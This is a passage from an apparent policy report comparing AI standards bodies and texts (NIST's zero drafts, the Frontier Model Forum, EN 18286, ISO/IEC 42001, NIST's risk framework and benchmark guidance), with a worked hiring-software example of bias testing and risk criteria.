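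Once NIST submits a draft, it no longer decides the final text. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose the draft to SC 42, whose members then vote on whether to take it up. If they do, the draft goes through the usual committee stages and ballots, during which other countries can rewrite any part of it. In the 2025 outline, NIST expected no more influence over the result than an ordinary contributor to a national body. But a year later, Amironesei and Dunietz expected the agency to "contribute heavily", though still as "just one voice among many". NIST does not plan to maintain its own version after the handover.

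The documentation draft already uses "shall" and "should" as ISO does, to make the move to a formal standard easier. Because a US government agency wrote the draft, Amironesei and Dunietz state that "shall" in it is not a federal order.

NIST still controls what the draft covers, at least until the handover, and one dispute over its coverage directly concerns safety. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, objected to leaving out whole AI systems (a model plus its interface, filters and other components). It argued that many of the most significant risks come from how the parts interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. It pointed to existing research on documenting systems and wanted NIST at least to name the subject as future work. The July draft does that, but still covers only models and datasets.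 Amironesei and Dunietz say there is too little literature on whole systems for a standard to build on. Under this draft, a company could fill in the model template correctly and tell the public nothing about the filters meant to stop the model from helping with a crime.

### The Forum, the coalition and the network

Other groups write guidance for themselves or for their industry, and none of them can do much to a member that ignores it.

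| Body | Who may join | Who approves a text | Example of its output | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | Organisations that NIST has screened | NIST | Input to the zero drafts | For unapproved public statements |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that build and deploy the most capable models | The Forum, whose board represents its members | Technical report on testing for dangerous capabilities | No public penalties |
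| Coalition for Secure AI | Organisations that pay to sponsor it; anyone can contribute to drafts | A sponsors' governing board, with a technical committee | Principles for the secure design of AI agents | No public penalties |
| International network of AI institutes | Governments and the EU, through their institutes | The members jointly | List of key practices for evaluating AI | None |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. New members must build frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety, which the Forum itself judges. University laboratories and consumer groups cannot join, although the Forum consults outside experts. Its technical reports describe how companies test models, set limits on risk and build safeguards. The reports are useful partly because company staff who do this work contribute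 to them, but the companies also control the Forum, which decides what the reports include.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This may do more for safety than the reports. If one company discovers that a certain phrasing gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the same phrasing may work on a competitor's model, and a warning would let the competitor fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check how much the companies tell each other, or how soon.

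The Coalition for Secure AI is more open. Anyone can propose changes to its working texts without paying, though sponsors hold the seats on the governing board. Google, Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and others launched it in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a software standards organisation. Its papers cover security topics, such as protecting the supply chain of software and data that goes into a model, and a company can ignore them and remain a sponsor. OASIS can submit its own standards to ISO and IEC's joint committee, which gives the coalition's work a possible path into the formal standards system, but publishing a paper through the coalition does not make it a standard.

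The international network differs from both because its members are public bodies. Since its first meeting, in San Francisco, it has dropped "safety" from its name, as CAISI did, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST reports that the network has published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems. Some practical cooperation happens between pairs of members. For example, the American and British institutes jointly tested models before their release.

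### Speed, expertise and dependence

The Risk Management Framework took 18 months from the request for information to the final text, half the time that ISO and IEC allow a project before it lapses. A single agency with a deadline can move fast, but it does not always do so. The zero drafts project, which is meant to speed things up, took 16 months to produce its first full text, and that text still has to go through all of SC 42's ballots.

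The stronger argument for government institutes and consortia is that they know more about the models. Leading developers give CAISSI early access to their models and waive their terms of service so that its staff can try to break the safeguards. CAISSI also has research agreements with METR, the think tank RAND and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. A national body's expert gets no such access by joining SC 42. Members of the Frontier Model Forum know even more about their own models, including unpublished test results.

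This knowledge comes from a few companies, which have an interest in guidance they can already meet. The Forum could, for example, describe its members' current testing as good practice even if a safer method existed that would delay every release by two months. In JTC 21, a consumer organisation could at least object to such a text during drafting. The Forum has responded that it wants to work with governments, academics and civil society, and its members have helped fund independent safety research. This brings in outside evidence but gives outsiders no vote. The coalition addresses the problem better by drafting openly, although its sponsors also keep the final decision.

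NIST is less exposed to any one company but more to the government of the day. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move may well improve coordination, but it also brings the people who test models closer to those who set policy on them. NIST's funding is also vulnerable. The 2020 law authorised up to $93.7 million for its AI work in the 2025 fiscal year, the last it covers, but Congress has to provide the money separately.

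NIST responds to worries about its independence by saying that its guidance is voluntary and that anyone can comment on a draft. For the zero drafts, it can also argue that other countries will make the final decision, since SC 42 can change or reject whatever a US administration puts into them. CAISI's guidelines on evaluating models have no such check, because NIST finalises them itself.

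## How long the work takes

EN 18286, the first AI Act standard with legal effect, took about 41 months from the Commission's request to its citation in the Official Journal. NIST wrote its guide to the risks of generative AI in about nine months. The table lists the main steps for these two documents and five others. The figures in brackets are rounded months since the previous step, so they do not always add up to the total. "prEN" marks a European draft.

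| Document | Clock starts | Later steps | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Commission's request, May 2023 | Enquiry opens, 30 October 2025 (29); adoption, 12 July 2026 (8); citation, 14 October 2026 (3) | 41 |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Commission's request, May 2023 | Project begins, 9 April 2024 (11); enquiry draft, May 2026 (25) | 36, unfinished |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, AI testing | Registration, February 2022 | Committee-draft ballot, 23 December 2024 (34); final ballot, 9 June 2025 (6); start of publication, 5 August 2025 (2) | 42 |
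| ISO/IEC 42001, European adoption only | International publication, December 2023 | European enquiry opens, 20 November 2025 (23); enquiry closes, 12 February 2026 (3) | 26, to end of enquiry |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Start of the legal deadline, January 2021 | Request for information, July 2021 (7); final text, 26 January 2023 (18) | 25 |
| NIST generative AI profile | Executive order, October 2023 | Final text, July 2024 (9) | 9 |
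| ETSI TS 104 223, AI security | UK government code, January 2025 | Publication, April 2025 (3) | 3 |

The totals are only roughly comparable because they have different starting points. ETSI began with a finished voluntary code from the UK government, which had consulted on a draft in 2024. The work took nearly a year if counted from that consultation. The row for ISO/IEC 42001 covers only the European bodies' plan to adopt the standard, not its original drafting.

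### Where the time went on EN 18286

The longest stage came before JTC 21 had a project. In September 2024, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported that JTC 21 had adopted the proposal for a quality management standard. By then, about 16 months had passed since the Commission's request, though experts may have sketched parts of the text before the proposal was adopted.

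Drafting then took about 13 months, including an internal ballot in June 2025. The public enquiry ran for 12 weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ETUC's February 2026 newsletter reports that the draft had too little support, both by number of countries and by their share of the population, and that it drew 1,288 comments. JTC 21 revised the draft and sent it to a Formal Vote, which closed on 11 June, as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records. Digital Policy Alert dates the formal adoption to a month later. The Commission cited the standard three months after that.

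The October 2025 shortcut did not speed up EN 18286, because it applies only after a positive enquiry. Even if it had applied, it could have saved less than five of the 41 months, the time between the end of the enquiry and the end of the Formal Vote. The failed enquiry vote also had an advantage, since JTC 21 had to deal with the comments before publication.

### Why the standards were late

The Commission sent its request more than a year before the AI Act came into force, so JTC 21 began work on standards for a law that legislators were still changing. The Commission replaced the request in 2025 to match the final Act. According to ETUC's December 2024 newsletter, the new version would also define "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The definition mattered because existing international standards mostly deal with risks to an organisation's own objectives, while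 the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights, as *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains. Because of these European requirements, JTC 21 declined in 2024 to develop its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO and IEC, so it had to write more of the text itself.

A comparison with another EU law suggests that the early request explains a good part of the 41 months. CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 about two years after the AI Act came into force. The first European standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That was also about two years after that law came into force. One standard for each law is thin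 evidence, but by this measure the AI committee does not look unusually slow. Delays are common in other fields too. Smith points out that the revision of a European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade.

At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission representatives said that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter. The committee was not short of members, since about 200 people had registered for the meeting, but far fewer people can write a workable test of whether a dataset is representative than can comment on a draft about datasets. The same newsletter asked for more contributions to the datasets draft. In September 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical board had tried to free up experts by postponing new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's November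 2025 newsletter.

The committee's size also caused trouble. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and heated disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance. Soon after the Act's adoption, the JRC stressed how hard it was to agree on new projects and their scope. Difficulty reaching agreement fits the chronology of EN 18286 better than a shortage of experts does, since the longest wait came before drafting formally began. The Commission also has a reason to prefer the shortage explanation, because it decided to make the request early.

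For some topics, nobody yet knows how to measure what the Act requires. JRC accepted that standards might be unable to set accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system, and asked drafters for rules on how to choose them. Similarly, the risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but gives no acceptable level itself, according to *AI Risk Management*, a project page of DIN, the German standards body. It is hard to estimate how many months this problem adds. But the first standard to be finished covers how a company organises its work, and the drafts on datasets, bias, robustness and cybersecurity, where measurement matters more, are all less advanced.

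Answering comments takes time even when experts agree on the science. At two minutes each, the 1,288 comments on EN 18286 would have filled more than five eight-hour days. The project editor therefore proposed answers in advance, and a five-day meeting in London in March 2026 was to discuss only the answers that someone wanted reconsidered. The risk management draft had received more than 400 requests to reconsider answers by December 2025, before it reached public enquiry. JTC 21's new calendar set strict time limits for this stage.

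The Commission now conducts its legal review before the public enquiry as well as after publication. The committee finished its risk management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, but the enquiry version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026. The review took only part of those five months, because a change to the draft's scope also needed approval. The review had a larger effect on the cybersecurity draft. The Commission found that this draft would not qualify for legal effect without a series of improvements, and the drafting team began a thorough rewrite.

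An early check may still save time overall. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that when it relied on outside consultants, quality problems commonly surfaced only when a standard was being considered for citation. EN 18286 was cited only three months after adoption, which is some evidence that the Commission's closer involvement helped.

Translation is probably a smaller cause. European standards have official English, French and German versions. BSI's *BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 7 May 2026 as the date of the British draft of the risk management standard. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that in Germany, DIN withdrew an English-only edition dated June and opened its public enquiry on a German and English edition on 11 September. DIN does not give a reason, so the four-month gap between the two countries may have had other causes. The enquiry draft of EN 18286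 had all three language versions, and its enquiry began within the month printed on the cover.

### Missed deadlines and unfinished drafts

The target date slipped from April 2025 to August 2025, then to 2026 and finally to the last quarter of that year. At the Copenhagen meeting, JTC 21 presented dates for each draft, and several of those dates slipped within weeks. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which gave the committee more time.

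| Draft | Plan | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Finish the draft by mid-December 2025 | Public enquiry; the German one ended on 11 November 2026 |
| Datasets (prEN 18284) | Submit to the Commission by 15 June 2026 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Open the enquiry on 23 January 2026, together with transparency and human oversight | Now a separate draft, under development in July 2026 |
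| Accuracy and robustness | Open the enquiry on 11 February 2026 | Ready for the Commission's review in February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Finish resolving comments by the end of January 2026 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | Open the enquiry by February 2026 | Under development in July 2026 |

The July positions come from *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet by Luxembourg's standards body, Portail Qualité. It shows that JTC 21 had split its draft on logging, transparency and human oversight into three. It lists no general draft on accuracy or robustness, and the old number of the standard on those topics, prEN 18229-2, now belongs to the transparency draft. But the data sheet lists only 17 of the committee's 35 unfinished projects, so the accuracy and robustness draft may well continue under another number.

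An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, also addresses logging. ISO and IEC are leading the work, and the European bodies are developing the standard in parallel. ISO listed it as a final draft in mid-2026. If the Commission approves it, it could cover at least part of the Act's record-keeping requirements.

The risk management draft is the closest of the six to completion. If the enquiry vote is positive, the October shortcut applies, though CEN and CENELEC would have only weeks to publish the standard before the end of 2026. If the vote is negative, judging by the timetable of EN 18286, a Formal Vote could not close for about another five months. The other drafts depend on this one because, for example, data and oversight measures are supposed to address the risks that a provider has identified. The enquiry draft of EN 18286, the finished standard, also referred readers to an annex of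 the risk management draft for more about fundamental rights. Since October 2026 a company has been able to show with legal effect that it has a proper quality system, but it has no cited standard for assessing the risks that the system is supposed to control.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on European standardisation to replace the 2012 law. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the changes are meant to speed up the process and bring in more small companies. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, so it is unlikely to help much with the current drafts.

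### The pace of AI

In March 2026, the month JTC 21 met in London on EN 18286, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve all the environments and that the most advanced AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup. ARC Prize verified the 100% score, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

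This happened in eight months. EN 18286 took more than eleven to get from the opening of its enquiry to citation, even with its text largely written. Suppose a committee had put a clause in an enquiry draft that spring requiring extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50% on ARC-AGI-3. The experts who wrote it might have seen it as a precaution for the distant future, but a model above that threshold would have been on sale before the standard had legal effect. Such a clause would also need to specify the test setup, because with a threshold of 80%, the same model would have been above the line on one setup and below it on the other.

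A jump on one reasoning benchmark does not measure all AI progress or make every rule about AI out of date, but committees have also struggled to keep up with much slower changes. ISO and IEC published their basic standards on AI terminology and on machine learning systems in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The amendments to add generative AI to both were still drafts in mid-2026. ISO and IEC have also finished TS 42119-2, the general overview in their series on testing AI. But the parts on systems that generate text and on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, were still at an early drafting stage.

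### Do process requirements last longer?

Defenders of standards can reply that a good standard doesn't need to name a benchmark. A requirement to test each new version before release, record the results and have a senior manager approve them makes as much sense for a 2026 model as for a 2023 one. On this view the 41 months matter less, because the text will still be useful when it is published.

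In a rough comparison of two standards that SC 42 published in 2023, the process standard has lasted better than the product standard. In mid-2026 ISO still listed ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management systems, as current, with no revision under way, and the European bodies had put the same text to an enquiry for adoption. ISO had already marked ISO/IEC 25059, a model of the qualities by which to judge an AI system, for revision, and voting on a new draft had closed.

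The comparison makes ISO/IEC 42001 look somewhat better than it should. ISO normally reviews a standard within five years of publication, and this one is not yet that old, so the lack of a revision does not mean that anyone has checked whether it is still suitable. SC 42 is also writing separate guidance on how to implement it, which suggests that users need more than the standard provides.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, another process text from 2023, has held up less well. NIST added the generative AI profile 18 months after publishing the framework and released a draft of version 2.0 in December 2026, less than four years after the first version. Many benchmarks stay useful for a much shorter time. But the framework needed a supplement as soon as generative AI became common, even though organisations can apply its general advice to any system.

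The argument is therefore right about the wording of process requirements but weaker on what they achieve. A requirement to "test each new version for dangerous abilities" will not go out of date, but a company could meet it in 2026 by running the same tests it ran in 2023 and learn almost nothing about its model. Someone has to keep updating the tests, and if the standard leaves that to the company, the company can comply with outdated ones.

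### Quicker kinds of document

ISO and IEC committees can publish a technical specification after a vote among their own members, without an enquiry of all national bodies. A specification rests on narrower agreement than a full standard, and in Europe it cannot give companies a presumption of conformity. Skipping the enquiry can also save little time. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (TS 42119-2, 2025) took 34 months to reach its committee-draft ballot, while its final ballot lasted eight weeks. The specification on functional safety, which SC 42 agreed to ballot in April 2023, was still at the committee-draft stage in mid-2026.

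Even a document without requirements can take a long time. JTC 21 is writing a technical report to explain how the AI Act standards fit together, partly to help companies while the standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* states that the report will bring no presumption of conformity. ETUC expected the report to reach enquiry in early 2026, but it was still unfinished in July.

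A workshop agreement requires no national votes. Whoever joins the workshop writes and approves the text, and ISO aims to publish such agreements within a year. This process suits a narrow technical question on which a few dozen specialists broadly agree. It is a poor way to decide how much risk the public should bear, because companies that send more people can have more say, and no national body has to consult anyone else before publication. A workshop agreement also has no legal effect under the AI Act.

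Maintainers keep living benchmarks up to date with AI by replacing tasks that have become too easy or have leaked into training data, which they can do within weeks. As a result, a score of 80% this year may not be comparable to 80% last year. This is a nuisance for researchers and a bigger problem for regulators, because if a standard requires a minimum score on a living benchmark, the maintainers change the requirement whenever they change the tasks, without an enquiry or a vote.

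A committee can also fast-track a text from outside. ISO and IEC's joint committee lets approved organisations submit a finished specification, which then goes straight to a vote of national bodies. A ready text can save a lot of time. ETSI's AI security specification came out three months after the British code on which it builds. But its original writers make the main choices in such a text. Experts from other countries see it only once its structure is fixed, and a national body that dislikes the whole approach can do little except vote against it. A finished text also doesn't guarantee speed. ISO/IEC 42001 needed no new drafting for Europe, but CEN and CENELEC still took 23 months to open an enquiry on it.

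## What risk-management standards require

ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and EN 18286 describe how an organisation should find and control the risks of its AI systems, but none sets a maximum acceptable level of risk. This section illustrates what they require with a hypothetical 60-employee company that sells software for ranking job applicants. An employer uploads a few hundred applications, the software ranks them, and the employer interviews the highest-ranked applicants.

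The company has tested its software on old applications from 2,000 women and 2,000 men whom experienced recruiters had judged qualified. The software ranked 12% of the women too low to get an interview, compared with 8% of the men. The company now has to decide whether it can sell software with a gap of four percentage points.

### ISO/IEC 42001

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company first decides which parts of its business the management system covers. Top management then adopts an AI policy, which must commit the company to meeting applicable requirements, including legal ones, and to improving the system over time. Management must also give someone the authority to keep the system in line with the standard, and make someone responsible for reporting back to management on how well it works.

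Next, the company must set risk criteria, the rules that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The standard requires these criteria but does not supply them. If the company decides that a gap of up to five points between men and women is acceptable, its software passes. A competitor with a limit of two points would have to act on the same test result. Both can conform to the standard if they apply their own criteria consistently and keep records. An auditor can ask whether a five-point limit fits the company's policy and its commitment to obey discrimination law, but the standard does not provide another limit to use instead.

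In the risk assessment, the company identifies risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives. It considers the consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, estimates how likely they are where it can, and compares the results with its criteria. It must also carry out an impact assessment, which covers only the consequences for individuals and society. During the impact assessment, it might notice that some employers reject everyone ranked below twentieth without reading their applications, which makes a low ranking much more harmful. The company must consider the impact assessment in its risk assessment, but can decide how much weight to give it.

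The company then chooses controls, which are measures for dealing with the risks. An annex to the standard lists 38 of them under nine headings. They include recording where training data came from, giving outsiders a way to report harm, and planning how to tell users about incidents. The company compares its own measures with this list to check that it has not missed any it needs. It then writes a statement of applicability, which names the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The reporting channel for outsiders, for example, is not compulsory in itself, so the company could leave it out on the grounds that applicants deal with the employer. That is a poor reason, since the applicants are the people the software can harm, and a good auditor would challenge it.

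Management must approve the plan for treating the risks and accept whatever risk remains. If the software goes on sale with the four-point gap, there should therefore be a record of who agreed to it.

The company audits itself at planned intervals, using people who can judge the work impartially, and management reviews the results. Suppose the internal auditor finds that the company released a new version without running the bias test. The company must correct the failure and deal with its consequences, which here probably means running the test late and warning customers if the result is bad. It must also consider why the failure happened. If the release schedule left no time for testing, the company changes the schedule and later checks whether the change worked.

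ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives more detailed advice on assessing AI risks. It adapts ISO 31000, a general risk-management standard, and describes typical sources of risk such as poor training data and a high degree of automation. It could help the company realise that a model trained on past hiring decisions may learn the prejudices of past recruiters. But the standard contains only guidance, so no auditor can find that the company has failed to meet it.

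### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* covers risks to individuals, organisations and society. It groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to an online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, these functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Most describe an outcome and leave the organisation to work out how to reach it.

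To govern, the company sets up policies, responsibilities and training for its work on AI risks, and plans how to withdraw the software safely. To map, it describes what the software is for, who uses it, whom it affects and how much risk the company will tolerate. At this stage the company might learn that some customers hire nurses and others warehouse staff, but that it has tested the software only on applications for office jobs.

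Measuring builds on that description and, according to the law firm Akin Gump, can involve numerical methods, qualitative ones or both, along with input from independent experts. This step includes the test of wrongly rejected applicants and could include interviews with recruiters about how much they trust the ranking. To manage the risks it has found, the company assigns money and staff to them, starting with the most serious, and decides whether to go ahead with the product. The framework advises organisations to halt development and deployment safely when the risk is unacceptable, for instance when severe harm is already occurring. But it does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, so the company again chooses its own limit on the gap.

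NIST also publishes a playbook of suggested actions, and profiles that adapt the framework to a technology or an industry. If the ranking software uses a language model to summarise applications, the 2024 generative AI profile is relevant. One of the 12 risks it lists is "confabulation", when a model makes things up, such as a degree the applicant does not have. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for another profile on critical infrastructure.

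An auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001 but not against NIST's framework. The framework has no "shall" clauses, organisations choose which parts to use, and NIST has not defined what would count as a pass. One outcome it lists is that policies for handling AI risks are "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively". Two competent auditors could read the same policies and disagree about whether they are effective, and the framework has no criteria for deciding which auditor is right.

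Secure Controls Framework has tried to make NIST's framework easier to check. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2025) links NIST's outcomes to controls in a separate catalogue. It matches the outcome on policies with a control on publishing documents about cybersecurity and data protection, but describes the two as only partly overlapping. An auditor could check whether a company has those documents, but that would be an audit against the catalogue rather than NIST's framework. A company's claim to be "compliant" with NIST's framework has no fixed meaning.

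### SI Risk Management Framework 2.0

NIST released the draft of version 2.0 for public comment on 9 December 2026. The draft has a new name but keeps the same four functions, so a company that organised its work around version 1.0 can probably keep the basic structure.

Changes to the wording may matter more, because the White House has told NIST to remove references to diversity and certain other subjects. The most obvious candidate for removal in version 1.0 is a category under the govern function that prioritizes diversity and inclusion in the workforce that handles AI risks. Without it, the hiring company would lose a reason to have people from different backgrounds examine its software. Version 1.0 covers testing for harmful bias separately, and the law requires NIST to keep that testing in the framework.

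### Risk to the company and risk to applicants

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a company applying that definition usually considers its own objectives. Suppose the ranking software assesses 10,000 qualified women in a year. At an error rate of 12%, it wrongly denies 1,200 of them an interview, 400 more than at the men's rate of 8%. The company estimates a 5% chance each year of losing a discrimination case that would cost it €400,000. Its expected loss is €20,000 a year, while retraining the model would cost €150,000. If the company counts only its own money and expects to replace the model within a few years, it will not retrain the model to close the gap.

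The harm to the 400 women is almost certain. They lose interviews every year the software stays in use, and most will never find out why. A low risk of being sued may even mean that the people affected cannot see what has happened to them.

This difference led the Commission and its Joint Research Centre (JRC) to judge the international standards insufficient for the AI Act. The JRC wanted the European standards to cover products as well as organisations, from the first idea for a system to its use after sale. Under its approach, the hiring company would choose data measures that suit the risks to applicants, and would use tests with appropriate metrics and thresholds to show that its safeguards work.

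JRC also pointed out that documents containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. That rules out ISO/IEC 23894 for this purpose. But JRC also warned that a large number of requirements would be counterproductive, especially if they were abstract or open-ended.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess the impact of its AI systems on the people affected, and NIST's framework also covers them. However, the company can decide for itself how much harm to those people counts against its other objectives.

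### EN 18286

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to have a quality management system with 13 listed elements. EN 18286 follows that article. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a BSI webinar by Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), compares the standard with ISO/IEC 42001. BSI sells training and certification for AI standards, so it has a commercial interest in telling companies that they need more than they already have, but its comparison is specific enough to be useful.

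The two standards share many management requirements, covering leadership, planning, staff competence, documents, and the evaluation and improvement of the system. EN 18286 also has requirements for the product's life cycle, which Naderi and colleagues liken to those in the quality standard for medical devices. The table uses their comparison, with examples for the hiring software.

| Element of Article 17 | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers | What the company does under EN 18286 |
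|---|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act | No equivalent | Plans how the software will meet each legal requirement, including after changes |
| Design and testing of each system | Requirements for the process, and controls the company can select | Writes requirements for the ranking software and tests the software against them |
| Data management | Controls the company can select | Sets procedures for collecting, labelling and checking old applications |
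| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Gathers evidence from employers on how the software treats applicants |
| Reporting serious incidents | No equivalent | Prepares to report them to the authorities |
| Communication with authorities | No equivalent | Decides who answers their questions, and how |

The Act's duty to report serious incidents to a regulator could cover unlawful discrimination by hiring software, because its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company might have a plan for telling its customers about the problem, if it had selected that control. Unlike customers, a regulator can order the company to fix the software or take it off the market.

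In ISO's general vocabulary for quality management, a product has quality to the degree that it meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. An employer who wants a quick shortlist might be satisfied with the ranking software. In EN 18286, quality instead means meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights, so the company can't make up for unlawful treatment of applicants by satisfying its customers.

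An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore no substitute for meeting EN 18286, and it also brings no presumption of conformity. The certificate covers how an organisation governs its AI work, while EN 18286 covers whether that work keeps each of a defined set of AI systems in line with the Act. If the company launches a second product that scores video interviews, it can run both products under the same management system, but EN 18286 requires separate evidence for each. A company with a certificate can still reuse much of its existing work, such as its policy, training records and internal audits.

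EN 18286 is neither a risk management system nor a procedure for assessing whether a product conforms to the Act. The company has to look to the risk management standard, which is unfinished, and the draft contains no figure to compare with the four-point gap. The company's argument does change, because it must defend its limit by reference to the applicants' rights and cannot rely on the saving of €130,000.

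The standard is also much weaker outside the high-risk categories. Naderi and colleagues reviewed each clause for providers of other systems and judged that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of the clauses, that about 37% would need reinterpretation, and that the remaining 16% depend on the Act's high-risk rules and would have little content without them. The maker of a customer-service chatbot could still learn useful habits from EN 18286, but if no regulatory requirements apply to the chatbot, saying it has "quality" in the standard's sense means almost nothing.

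### Whether a good process makes a safe product

The hiring company could do everything that ISO/IEC 42001 requires and still sell software that wrongly rejects 400 more qualified women a year than it would at the rate for qualified men. It has a policy, a written limit of five points, a proper test, a manager's signature and a clean internal audit. The main criticism of management-system standards is that they make a company show it has considered a risk but do not make it reduce the risk to any particular level. A developer could likewise comply after testing whether its model helps people make a pathogen, finding that it does, recording the result and having an executive accept the risk.

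A certificate could even do harm if buyers misread it. An employer who sees one on the company's website may assume that somebody has checked the rankings for fairness and decide not to run its own tests of the software.

Defenders of these standards can reply that a threshold works only with an auditable process behind it. Suppose a law limited the gap between men and women to two points. Someone would have to define a "qualified" applicant, choose the test applications and keep them out of the training data. The company would also have to record every test and which version it tested. Otherwise it could try 20 definitions of "qualified" and report only the one that brought the gap under two points.

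The size of the test matters as well. With 2,000 women and 2,000 men, the standard error of the gap, a measure of how far it would typically vary by chance, is about 0.9 points:

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 2,000 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 2,000) ≈ 0.009

A measured gap of four points is then very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 women and 100 men, the standard error would be about 4.2 points, larger than the gap. On a test that small, software with no real difference between the sexes could easily fail a two-point limit, and software with a serious bias could pass.

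The reply is correct, but it shows only that a process is necessary. It justifies management-system standards as a first step towards limits on the product, and that justification weakens the longer those limits are missing. In Europe, the next step is meant to be standards on risk, data and accuracy, but even under those standards the JRC expects providers to choose many of the thresholds themselves.

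A more modest standard could require companies to publish the limits they set and the results they measure, without experts having to agree on a number. An employer could then see that one company tolerates a gap of five points and its competitor only two, and buy accordingly. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to document their risk criteria, but not to show them to the employers who buy the software or the applicants it ranks.

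## What guidance on testing and evaluation specifies

A published test result means little unless readers know how the tester produced it. Suppose an AI model has a 30% chance of answering any question in a set correctly, and the tester lets it try each question five times. Its average score across all attempts is 30%. If the tester counts a question as solved when any of the five attempts succeeds, the score rises to about 83%. If at least three attempts must succeed, it falls to about 16%. Several standards and guides now specify how to make and report such choices, but almost none sets a score that a system must reach.

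### Software testing applied to AI

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of software-testing standards to AI systems. That series covers how to plan a test, which records to keep and how to choose test cases. It takes a risk-based approach, in which testers work out what could go wrong and put most of their effort where a failure would be most likely or most harmful.

Software is hard to test when the correct output is unknown, and AI makes this old problem much worse. To test a payroll program, a tester enters a salary and compares the program's answer with the correct tax. But nobody has a correct ranking of 300 job applicants to compare with the output of hiring software. Metamorphic testing, one of the techniques in the older series, avoids this problem by comparing the outputs for two related inputs. The tester changes only an applicant's first name, from Peter to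 Petra, and runs the ranking again. The applicant's position should stay the same, even if the tester doesn't know what the correct position is.

Suppose 20 out of 500 applicants move by more than ten places. The tester has found a fault and measured how common it is, but the specification sets no limit to compare the 4% against. The organisation sets its own criteria in the test plan.

Part 3 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series covers verification and validation, the checks that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. The parts on generated text and red teaming are still unfinished, so anyone who wants detailed instructions for testing a language model has to look outside ISO.

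### Choosing, running and reporting a benchmark

NIST's draft guide to benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, came out in January 2026 and covers automated evaluations, in which software scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its main readers as technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI. The draft explains how to choose an objective and a benchmark, run the test, and analyse and report the results.

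The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes, built on that draft in July 2026. Their guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, adds practical detail for outside testing firms.

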